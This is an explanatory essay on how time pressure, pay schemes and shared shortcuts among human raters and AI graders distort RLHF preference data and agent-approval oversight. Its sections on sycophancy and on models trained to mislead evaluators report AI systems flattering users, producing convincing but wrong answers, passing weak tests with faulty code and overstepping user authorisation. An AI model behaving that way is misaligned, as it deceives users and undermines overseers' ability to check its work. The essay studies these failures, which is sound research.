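Ten interviews can't show how common these conditions are. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a larger study by AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, an advocacy group. Between April and July 2025, they surveyed 160 US data workers, including raters and content moderators, and interviewed 15 of them. The median wage was $15 an hour. About 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those, or at least a third of the whole sample, felt that it was often too short for accurate work. They recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with complaints, so the true share among all raters could be lower.

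The interviews show how a time allowance can lower a rater's hourly pay for careful work. A worker for the contractor Telus had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes got paid for five. At $14 an hour, they would earn $1.17 for those ten minutes, or $7 an hour. Under this rule, even raters on an hourly wage aren't paid for the extra time they take, so they have less reason to review carefully.

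A rater who watches five minutes of a three-hour video at normal speed sees less than 3% of it. The rater will almost certainly miss a brief violation at a random point, and the video will pass by default.

On some projects at Outlier, another platform, workers get nothing for a task if they don't submit it within the time limit. Suppose the limit is an hour and the pay is $21 an hour, roughly the median for the independent contractors in the survey. A rater who is still undecided after 59 minutes has a strong reason to submit something, because they would earn nearly $21 by submitting then and nothing if they ran over. The platform's log will then show almost an hour of work, which makes the rating look careful.

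Skipping a task is often the honest response when the time limit is too short. More than 60% of the workers surveyed said they skipped or escalated tasks for this reason at least occasionally, and 33% did so frequently. But a worker who skips a task may then have to wait for another. Two-thirds of them spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% received any pay for that time.

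Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes similar conditions at another employer, where software scored workers on speed and reassigned tasks that ran over time. In Salomons's previous job, in government, staff double-checked even the swimming-pool timetable. This is one person's account, but it fits the survey.

### Rating the parts you understand

Raters' loss of the right to skip tasks is better documented than most of these complaints. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes the guidelines GlobalLogic gave people rating Google's Gemini models. GlobalLogic previously told raters to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise", for instance in coding or maths. It later told them not to skip specialised topics but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked the knowledge.

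This is partly reasonable. A rater who knows no chemistry can still tell whether an explanation is clear and in the format the user asked for, and Google replied that it wants feedback on style and format too. The problem arises when the rater has to give one overall score. A well-written answer with a wrong dose will then score well, and only someone who reads the rater's note will learn that nobody checked the dose.

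Google has also replied that these ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", much as it said in 2024 and in the Bard period. If that is right, a careless score from one of these raters never becomes a training label. It could still influence which model people get, because a company that compares two versions using these scores will tend to choose the one that hurried raters prefer. Google does train Gemini 3 Pro on human preferences, but it doesn't identify the people who supplied them. Google's reply may be true of the raters in the news, but we can't tell from it whether other raters' scores are used in training.

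### What the job rewards

A rater's pay and continued work seem to depend mostly on speed. One worker recalled the head of Google's rating projects telling a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job". Employers also check quality. A Telus rater gets quality-control tasks every week, and a GlobalLogic rater in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy. But only 14% of workers surveyed thought the requirements for staying in good standing were completely clear.

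When there is no answer key, "accuracy" can easily come to mean agreement with someone else. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said a reviewer without that expertise had marked their work down. Managers at the company often discouraged appeals and advised people to raise their average by completing more tasks.

Suppose a rater notices a false claim and thinks that a hurried colleague has a 30% chance of noticing it too. Reporting the error carries a 70% risk of disagreement, and perhaps a meeting about it, compared with a 30% risk for staying quiet. A rater who wants to avoid meetings will stay quiet. If the two raters meet and agree on a score, the developer sees matching scores and may count them as independent opinions, although one rater may have given in.

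Raters who look for violations have a similar reason to leave the boxes unticked, because an unmarked violation causes trouble only if someone else finds it. This is an inference from how the work is organised, as the interviews don't show how often raters let violations through.

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. For each conversation, they read the user's prompt, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. Having to write the summary makes it harder to rate the answers without reading the prompt.

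A week later Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Other contractors check submissions for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very quick completion. Slow raters may lose pay, and very fast raters on these projects come under suspicion. Raters are probably safest working at the expected pace, even when a task needs more time.

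Another contractor, who had worked on models for several AI companies, told Cox that they either paid no attention and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. Neither habit is mainly a way to save time, and checking for AI-written text would not detect either.

### From complaints to measurements

None of these interviews measures accuracy. Raters may feel that 15 minutes is too short and still judge about as well as they did in 30, if they used to spend the second half rereading. An employer could test this by randomly giving some raters 15 minutes and others 30 to check answers with known errors. Companies that already set timers and run quality-control tasks have most of what they need to do this.

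*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common failures of preference collection, because hurried annotators may rely on superficial features. It recommends setting realistic times, reviewing unusually fast work and avoiding pay schemes that penalise deliberation. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions could change how the same person judges from one hour to the next, which developers would miss if they looked only for lasting differences between raters.

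*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) provides related evidence from three annotators who labelled texts for sentiment in successive batches. It counted how many times in a row each person gave the same label. The average run grew from 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Runs of five or more became more common for two of the three annotators from the fifth batch onward, when agreement between annotators fell most steeply.

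The researchers call this "autopilot", and they may be right, but a change in the texts could lengthen the runs too. If a fraction *p*<sub>i</sub> of texts deserves label *i* and the order is random, even a perfectly attentive annotator produces an average run of about

$$\frac{1}{1-\sum_i p_i^2}$$

With three equally common labels, that is 1.5. If one label covers 60% of the texts and the others 20% each, it is about 1.8, so a later batch with more texts of one kind would produce nearly the whole increase. The drop in agreement makes it more plausible that the annotators were on autopilot, though harder texts could also lower agreement. With only three annotators, one person's bad week would affect the results a lot.

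### One dangerous command

People who approve an AI agent's actions are easier to test, because a researcher can plant an action that nobody should approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. Claude Code is the company's programming agent, which can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of one routine request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ran.

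Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in the session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic doesn't mention a time limit, so the study measures the effect of repetition, not time pressure. It also doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If the vendor inserted it after a fixed number of minutes, testers who clicked quickly would have seen more requests by then, so the late group would have included more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't give the size of the late group either, but the overall rate of 13.6% suggests it was at most around 300 people, so the 5% probably represents 15 refusals or fewer. That is still enough to make a real difference between the early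 and late groups likely.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway because it could do no harm there. Developers working on their own projects would presumably be more cautious. But the environment was as artificial at the start of a session as at the end, so its artificiality explains the low overall rate better than it explains the decline.

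### Fatigue, rarity or not reading

Psychologists have studied declining attention since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss signals after a short time on watch. In experiments published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that, a decline researchers call the vigilance decrement.

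Mackworth's result fits the approval study only partly. The jumps his subjects watched for were brief and easy to miss, whereas a permission request stays on the screen until the user answers it. The testers were also far less vigilant than his subjects early on, when they refused about one dangerous command in six, and they lost a much larger share of that vigilance.

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported an experiment in which people searched cluttered images for tools, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner and to need more evidence before reporting a target.

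Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such decisions, shows how much of this can happen without any fatigue. Suppose each command gives the user a sense of alarm, which varies randomly. Dangerous commands produce more alarm on average, by *d* standard deviations, and the user refuses whenever the alarm exceeds a threshold *c*. If a fraction *p* of commands is dangerous, and a missed danger is exactly as bad as a needless refusal, the best threshold is

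$$c=\frac{d}{2}+\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

As danger becomes rarer, the threshold rises and even an ideal user catches less.

| Share of dangerous commands refused | Half are dangerous | One in 100 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Danger hard to recognise (*d* = 2) | 84% | 10% |
| Danger easy to recognise (*d* = 4) | 98% | 80% |

The top right figure is close to the testers' actual catch rate, but their command was *clearly* dangerous, so the bottom row applies. In that row, the catch rate would still be about 80% if rarity alone set the threshold. In real work, missing a danger is also usually much worse than refusing needlessly, which should lower the threshold and raise the catch rate further. So a raised threshold probably doesn't explain most of the misses. It is more likely that most testers didn't read the command, unless many approved it because the environment was artificial.

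We can express this as a careful share, the fraction of items that an overseer examines properly. If testers who read the command refused it 80% of the time, a catch rate of 13.6% means about 17% of testers read it. Under the same assumption, the careful share would have been about 21% early in the session and 6% late.

The share of requests that testers read carefully could fall because they get tired or because they learn that dangerous requests are rare, and Anthropic's figures can't separate the two. Under a simple rule from the mathematician Laplace, the chance that the next request is dangerous after *n* safe ones in a row is 1/(*n* + 2), which is about 14% after five requests and about 2% after 50. A tester who reasoned this way would see about one-seventh as much reason to read the next request after 50 safe ones as after five, even if they weren't tired. A rest break would help with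 tiredness but wouldn't change what the tester had learned.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites similar findings from research on other kinds of warnings: people pay less attention to a warning each time it reappears, and displaying a permission request doesn't ensure that they understand it.

The rating task closest to the approval study is looking for rare safety violations in a long queue of acceptable answers. Comparing two ordinary answers doesn't involve watching for a rare event, so the study is better evidence about missed violations than about how well raters choose between answers.

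### People against an automated check

Anthropic ran the study to compare people with auto mode, in which another AI model decides whether an action may go ahead. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands, and its performance did not change with the length of the session. Anthropic reports the totals and the two cases of disagreement, and the other numbers can be calculated from these.

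| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People refused 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where their help would have mattered most. Requiring approval from both the person and the check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, so someone else should repeat the study. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent developer Willison (2026) readily accepts that people stop paying attention to constant requests. Willison also notes that the automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for outside confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

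Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the testers refused, so the study can't compare needless refusals. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's own staff. It let through 17% of a set of real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. That is about nine misses out of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from under 10% to nearly 30%. These actions were also harder to judge than a planted command. In most of the misses the company examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. The same article warns that auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

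That warning is consistent with the study, which measured how people typically click through requests, not how well they can review a command when they try.

Anthropic also studied sessions from real projects that its safety systems had already flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Using real projects partly addresses the objection about artificial conditions, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

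### Why people read plans

In ordinary use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole task.

A user who read every request carefully would still approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe, so the 97% approval rate isn't in itself evidence of carelessness. Anthropic's earlier article put the rate at 93%. The rise could mean that the agent now makes fewer bad requests, that people pay less attention, or that different people are using it. Many of the least patient users no longer see these requests, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off. The remaining approvals may therefore come from people who are more cautious than average.

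Users have more to gain from reading a plan than a command. They may reject a plan even if they see no danger in it, because they want a different design or a smaller change, and most developers have opinions about how their own software should work. Suppose reading a plan takes two minutes and reading a command takes 20 seconds. At the observed rejection rates, a user would spend about five minutes reading for each plan they reject and about 11 minutes for each command they reject. A plan also covers dozens of later actions, so changing it can prevent a lot of wasted work.

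Plans are also easier to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions without a prompt, in some cases because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Spending longer on a command helps little if the user can't work out what it does, whereas a plan in plain English describes what the agent intends to do.

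A plan also comes before the work starts, when the user is still thinking about the task, while a permission request interrupts them later, often when they are busy with something else and want the agent to finish. *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

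But nobody planted a dangerous step in the plans. A user could reject 39 of 100 plans over taste and still overlook the one that deletes a database. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but a fair comparison with the 13.6% would need plans with known faults.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft has argued that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both describe approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. If people get fewer requests, each one is more likely to matter. This should raise the share that people check carefully, whether tiredness or learning caused the decline. But something else must now decide which actions are important, and the user never sees its mistakes.

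Users can also set standing rules in advance, which is closer to reviewing a plan. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares such rules with approval of each action and with automated review, using people without a professional software background. It measures both whether the agent oversteps and whether it completes the actions the task requires, so a method that refuses everything would score poorly.

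Experienced users seem to have found a partial substitute for checking each action beforehand, which is to step in when something looks wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that they turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting works for a coding mistake whose effects build up slowly, but it comes too late for a deleted file.

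## Does careless rating average out, or does the model learn it?

A developer who collects a hundred thousand comparisons can tolerate many mistakes if they cancel out. Whether they cancel out depends on how raters choose between outputs they haven't read.

### A coin flip or a shortcut

Let *s* be the careful share of the raters' comparisons, and let *q* be the chance that a careful rater prefers the better answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, assume that a careless rater in effect flips a coin. The better answer then wins with probability

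$$s\,q+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

If 60% of comparisons get proper attention, careful raters are right 80% of the time, and the remaining comparisons are decided at random, the better answer wins 68% of the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5). That is lower than the 80% it would win with careful raters alone. But it would still win more than half of comparisons with any share of careful rating above zero, as long as careful raters are right more than half the time.

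Suppose instead that careless raters always pick the longer answer, and the better answer is shorter. Only careful raters ever choose the better answer, so it wins with probability *sq* = 0.48, and the worse answer wins more often. This happens whenever the share of careful raters is below 1/(2*q*), which is 62.5% here.

Adding raters helps in the first case and hurts in the second. The table shows the chance that a majority picks the better, shorter answer.

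| Raters per pair | Careless raters flip a coin | Careless raters pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 48% |
| 25 | 97% | 42% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 10% |

When the better answer is the longer one, the shortcut helps, and raters who use it pick that answer 88% of the time. If half of all pairs are like this, their overall accuracy is the average of 48% and 88%, which is 68%. The coin-flippers are also right 68% of the time, so overall accuracy doesn't distinguish the two groups. Measuring agreement would rank the wrong group higher, because two raters who share the shortcut agree 64% of the time and two coin-flippers only 56%. To see the difference, the developer has to score raters separately on pairs where the better answer is the shorter one.

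### How much random error can a reward model absorb?

The Bradley–Terry formula converts a win rate of 80% into a lead of 1.39 points in the reward model's score, 68% into a lead of 0.75, and 48% into a deficit of 0.08. Random verdicts shrink the lead but don't change which answer scores higher. The reward model also averages across similar pairs, so the developer doesn't need dozens of verdicts on each pair.

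*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites research showing that neural networks can often tolerate a lot of random label error with only a moderate loss of performance. Liu and colleagues, however, cite studies in which noisy or flipped labels made alignment significantly worse, and report that noise exceeds 20% in many preference datasets. The coin-flip example is about that noisy, since half of the coin flips, or 20% of all verdicts, differ from what a careful rater would have chosen.

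Both can be right, because random error increases the amount of data needed. To be equally sure which of two answers is better, the developer in the example needs nearly four times as many verdicts as one whose raters are all careful. Collecting that many may be feasible for clear differences on common topics. For closely matched answers, or for a rare topic with few comparisons, random error can still hide which answer is better. Some of the reported noise is probably sincere disagreement, which careful reading would not remove.

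### How training turns a small lead into a habit

In the shortcut example, the longer and worse answer has a lead of only 0.08 points, from a vote of 52 to 48. The last step of RLHF can make that lead much more visible. In the idealized version of this step, training changes the odds of a long answer against a short one as follows:

$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times e^{\beta\,(r_{\text{long}}-r_{\text{short}})}$$

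Here β is how hard training pushes toward a high score, relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the model originally writes each kind of answer half the time, it ends up writing the long one 69% of the time with β = 10 and 98% of the time with β = 50, even though the raters were almost evenly split.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this effect for sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's own answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

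The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. On questions where the reward model favored agreement, choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user. On the other questions, it made the selected reply more truthful. Optimization therefore strengthens the reward model's good judgments as well as its bad ones, and the good ones were more common in this test.

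The effect also depends on how often the starting model already shows the behaviour. A push that raises a behaviour from 50% of answers to 69% raises one that began at 1% to only about 2%.

A few lopsided votes can outweigh many close ones. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply by 55 to 45 in each of nine pairs, but choose the correction by 90 to 10 in a tenth. The average score still favours correction, because the formula turns a lopsided vote into a large gap in score. A shared shortcut removes this protection. If raters give 40% of their verdicts to the agreeing reply without reading, no correction can win more than 60% of the vote, however blatant the error.

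### Which shortcuts do raters share?

Finished preference data give a rough idea of how common a shortcut is. If careless raters always choose the answer with a certain feature, and the feature is unrelated to quality, the answer with the feature wins a fraction 1 − *s*/2 of comparisons, where *s* is the share of raters who are careful. If 60% are careful, it wins 70% of the time.

By this measure, blind preference for length can be quite rare. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined data in which chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. If the two answers in a pair typically differ by 400 characters, the longer one won about 52% of the time, which would happen if raters blindly picked the longer answer in only 4% of comparisons. The 400 is a guess, but at 200 characters the figure is still only 8%.

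The preference for lists is stronger. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 examples from the training data of several reward models. When only one of two answers was in list format, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. If they otherwise chose each format equally often, they would have to pick the list blindly in 31% of these comparisons to produce that rate. The real share is probably lower, because lists are often easier to read. Answers with technical jargon won 54.4% of the time against answers without it.

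The researchers also rewrote answers to add one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Reward models and AI graders chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1%. People who judged a sample of these pairs mostly preferred lists too. But reward models favored jargon and vague claims much more than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's on more than half of those pairs. A reward model can apparently turn a slight bias in its training data into a strong one before the last step of training begins.

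Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school maths answers, which a researcher can pad or shorten without changing whether they are correct. An older model rewarded padding, while state-of-the-art ones could penalize it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that fixing a single bias tends to shift training toward other features that raters favour. It cites two methods that weakened the link between length and reward but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where length matters.

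*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites 2023 studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long.

The effect of flattery seems to depend on whom the model is flattering. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' test, people chose the flattering version about half the time, no more than chance. Their example praises the user's "insightful question" about exercise, and a rater who didn't write the question has little reason to enjoy that. People respond differently when the subject is their own behaviour. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a sycophantic model rated its responses as higher in quality.

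Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who writes a prompt also judges the answers. They have not tested this, but users who click thumbs-up are in that position. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that the company had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this weakened the influence of its main reward signal.

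The data show that raters' errors are often in the same direction, which contradicts the coin-flip model. They don't prove that hurry creates these preferences, since a user can read every word of a flattering answer and still like it.

### Convincing but wrong

For a while, Wen and colleagues' experiment was the best-known evidence that RLHF teaches models to fool their overseers. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who judged answers had three minutes per question, and the ten students who checked programs had ten minutes per program.

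| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41% → 65% |
| Questions, votes by users of a public chatbot-comparison site | +9.4 points | 47% → 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 30% → 48% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs after training than before, so they were not slacking.

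The evaluators with time limits only tested the finished models, although people often describe the study as training on hurried evaluators. The judgments behind the first reward came from people with no time limit. The programming task comes closest to training on careless review. In a pilot, evaluators wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests. The trained model's faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

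*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the original paper's code. The reward model for the questions was never given the story, so it could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training received so little of the story that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. In the 2026 rerun, it learned to give the same answer letter almost every time and invent support for it.

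They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they hid the story again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. The pattern therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text.

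Chandna and colleagues reran only the version that used votes from the chatbot site and did not repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain that model. They accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers and doubt only that this experiment shows how often it happens in ordinary RLHF.

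The flaw is still instructive because an overseer who can't see the story is an extreme case of one who doesn't have time to read it. Both have to judge an argument by how it sounds. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and when those models were wrong, they misled evaluators far less often.

### Do raters have a preference to report?

So far we have assumed that a careful rater has a real preference and a careless one fails to report it. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the careful rater has a real preference. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot, and those opinions are sensitive to how the question is worded.

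In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This was one of 44 cases in which somebody rated identical content at least 15 points apart. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had made one up on the spot in 32%. These cases were selected for inconsistency, so the percentages don't apply to ratings in general.

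A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Of the ratings of equivalent prompts, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points.

The more inconsistent half of raters also scored prompts as less harmful than the other half did, by about 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A developer's decision about whose ratings to keep could therefore change what a model learns to refuse.

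It is less clear that the new verdicts are better. A rater who gives almost everything a 95 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may favour strict raters over careful ones. Random clicking could also look like leniency, because a person who clicks anywhere on the scale averages 50, which is too low if most of the prompts deserve an 80. Random error favours neither answer when raters choose between two, but on a scale it pulls every average toward the middle.

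Inattention may not be the main cause either, because the dataset excluded people who failed attention checks. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They take seriously the objection that models trained with RLHF work well in practice, but point out that people may evaluate those models with the same flawed ratings.

Developers sometimes discard disputed comparisons instead of inconsistent raters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to judge 720 pairs of answers twice, once by scoring each answer separately and once by choosing between the two. Individual raters expressed the same preference both times in only 60% of cases, counting "no preference" as one of the options. Few pairs were highly disputed in both formats, so a developer who discards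 disputed pairs is partly discarding pairs that were disputed because of the format.

### Causes that every rater shares

Raters on a project usually read the same instructions, which can bias all their ratings in the same direction. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. In an experiment, the researchers changed people's preferences by influencing what they believed about an AI agent's abilities. If a developer's instructions overstate the model's abilities, extra raters will repeat the error.

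Working conditions could have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under sustained stress start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of verdicts come from people in this state, and each is 15 percentage points more likely to favour the comforting answer. The overall preference then shifts by

$$0.20\times 0.15=0.03$$

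or three points, however many raters there are. A vote that would have been 50–50 becomes 53–47, which is a lead of 0.12 in the reward model's score. With β = 10, a model that gave the comforting answer half the time would then give it about 77% of the time. The arithmetic would be the same for a rush to meet a quota, provided that it pushed raters in one direction.

Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and verdicts within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters together provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The three-point shift stays the same, but estimates of it become less certain.

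All these numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, and it presents no direct evidence that stress has changed any preference rater's verdicts. Most of what researchers know about strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where people see violent and abusive material for hours.

One proposed test uses only the finished models. A model that developers simply trained to sound warm should be warmer on every subject, whereas stressed raters would make it warmer mainly with users in distress. But careful raters could produce the same pattern, because a good reply to a grieving person should be warmer than one about train times. A more telling test would follow individual raters and check whether they choose more validating answers as their exposure to distressing material grows. That requires rater-level records, which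 outside researchers generally can't get. The vendor would also need to give raters comparable pairs at different points in a shift, to rule out the possibility that their choices changed only because the material they were rating did.

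## Do AI graders escape the problem?

An AI grader doesn't work shifts, so its ten-thousandth verdict should be as careful as its first. In Anthropic's approval study, the automated check worked as well late in a session as early on, while people's refusals fell sharply. An AI grader also doesn't lose pay by reading slowly, but the developer still has to pay for its reading.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, write the cost of grading *N* answers as

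$$C = N\,(\alpha B_{\text{in}} + \beta B)$$

where *B*<sub>in</sub> is the length of what the grader reads, *B* is the length of what it may write, and α and β are the prices per token (a chunk of text, usually a little shorter than a word). A grader that reasons before its verdict writes the reasoning out, so *B* works like a time limit. A million verdicts of 10 tokens each come to 10 million tokens. If the grader may use 8,192 tokens each time, the same verdicts could take over 8 billion.

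A developer who wants to save money can therefore put a grader in much the same position as a hurried rater by cutting its reasoning short, asking for many verdicts at once, or giving it a checklist of things that are quick to confirm. But unlike a rater who skims, the developer also ends up with the worse model that results.

### Does a longer look help?

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 small, freely available models as graders. Each grader saw a question, a reference answer and another model's solution, and judged the solution correct or incorrect. Thirteen of the graders could run in two settings, either giving a one-word verdict within 10 tokens or reasoning for up to 8,192 tokens. Each setting covered 64,824 verdicts. The table shows five of the 13 and their sizes in parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model.

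| Grader | Accuracy with 10 tokens | Accuracy with up to 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 43% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 77% | 87% |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 87% | 84% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 90% | 87% |

Reasoning helped the weakest grader most, while the four graders with 8 billion parameters or more all did slightly worse with it. On maths, eight of the 13 graders were more accurate when they gave quick verdicts, but on general tasks eight were more accurate when they reasoned. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 rose from 71% to 95% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

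Some of the harm from longer reasoning may come from the study's design. The researchers told graders giving quick verdicts to look only at the final answer, and they scored every verdict by whether the final answer was right. A grader that rejected a correct answer because of a bad step in the working would be marked wrong. The graders also had an answer key, which raters usually don't have.

*LLM-as-Jev* (2026) varied the limit on reasoning in smaller steps, using a small Qwen model that picks the best of several candidate answers. Up to 256 tokens of reasoning didn't significantly improve accuracy, because the model used them to restate the task. Beyond 512 tokens, accuracy rose steadily, reaching 94.8% at 4,096, mostly because the model did better on questions that take several steps. A developer who tried a limit of 200 tokens might wrongly conclude that reasoning doesn't help.

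*Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that larger graders gain less from reasoning, since they already do well without it. These results suggest that a short limit on reasoning does little harm when the grader only has to match an answer to a key, but much more when it has to work something out.

There is less evidence on asking a grader for many verdicts at once. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a set-up in which a single call to the grader scores every item on a checklist. For a checklist of 20 items and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the grader processes 1,000 tokens of answer instead of the 20,000 that separate calls would require. The danger is that the grader resembles a rater who fills in a whole form after one reading. A developer could measure the effect by having the grader score some items again, one at a time.

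### Judging by appearance

Some AI graders favour whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes last. Developers can correct this bias fairly easily by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results. Even randomizing the order helps, because it turns the bias into random error, like a careless rater's guesses, which does less damage than a shared shortcut. Neither remedy works for length or formatting, which stay the same in either position. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI graders favour lists, as people do.

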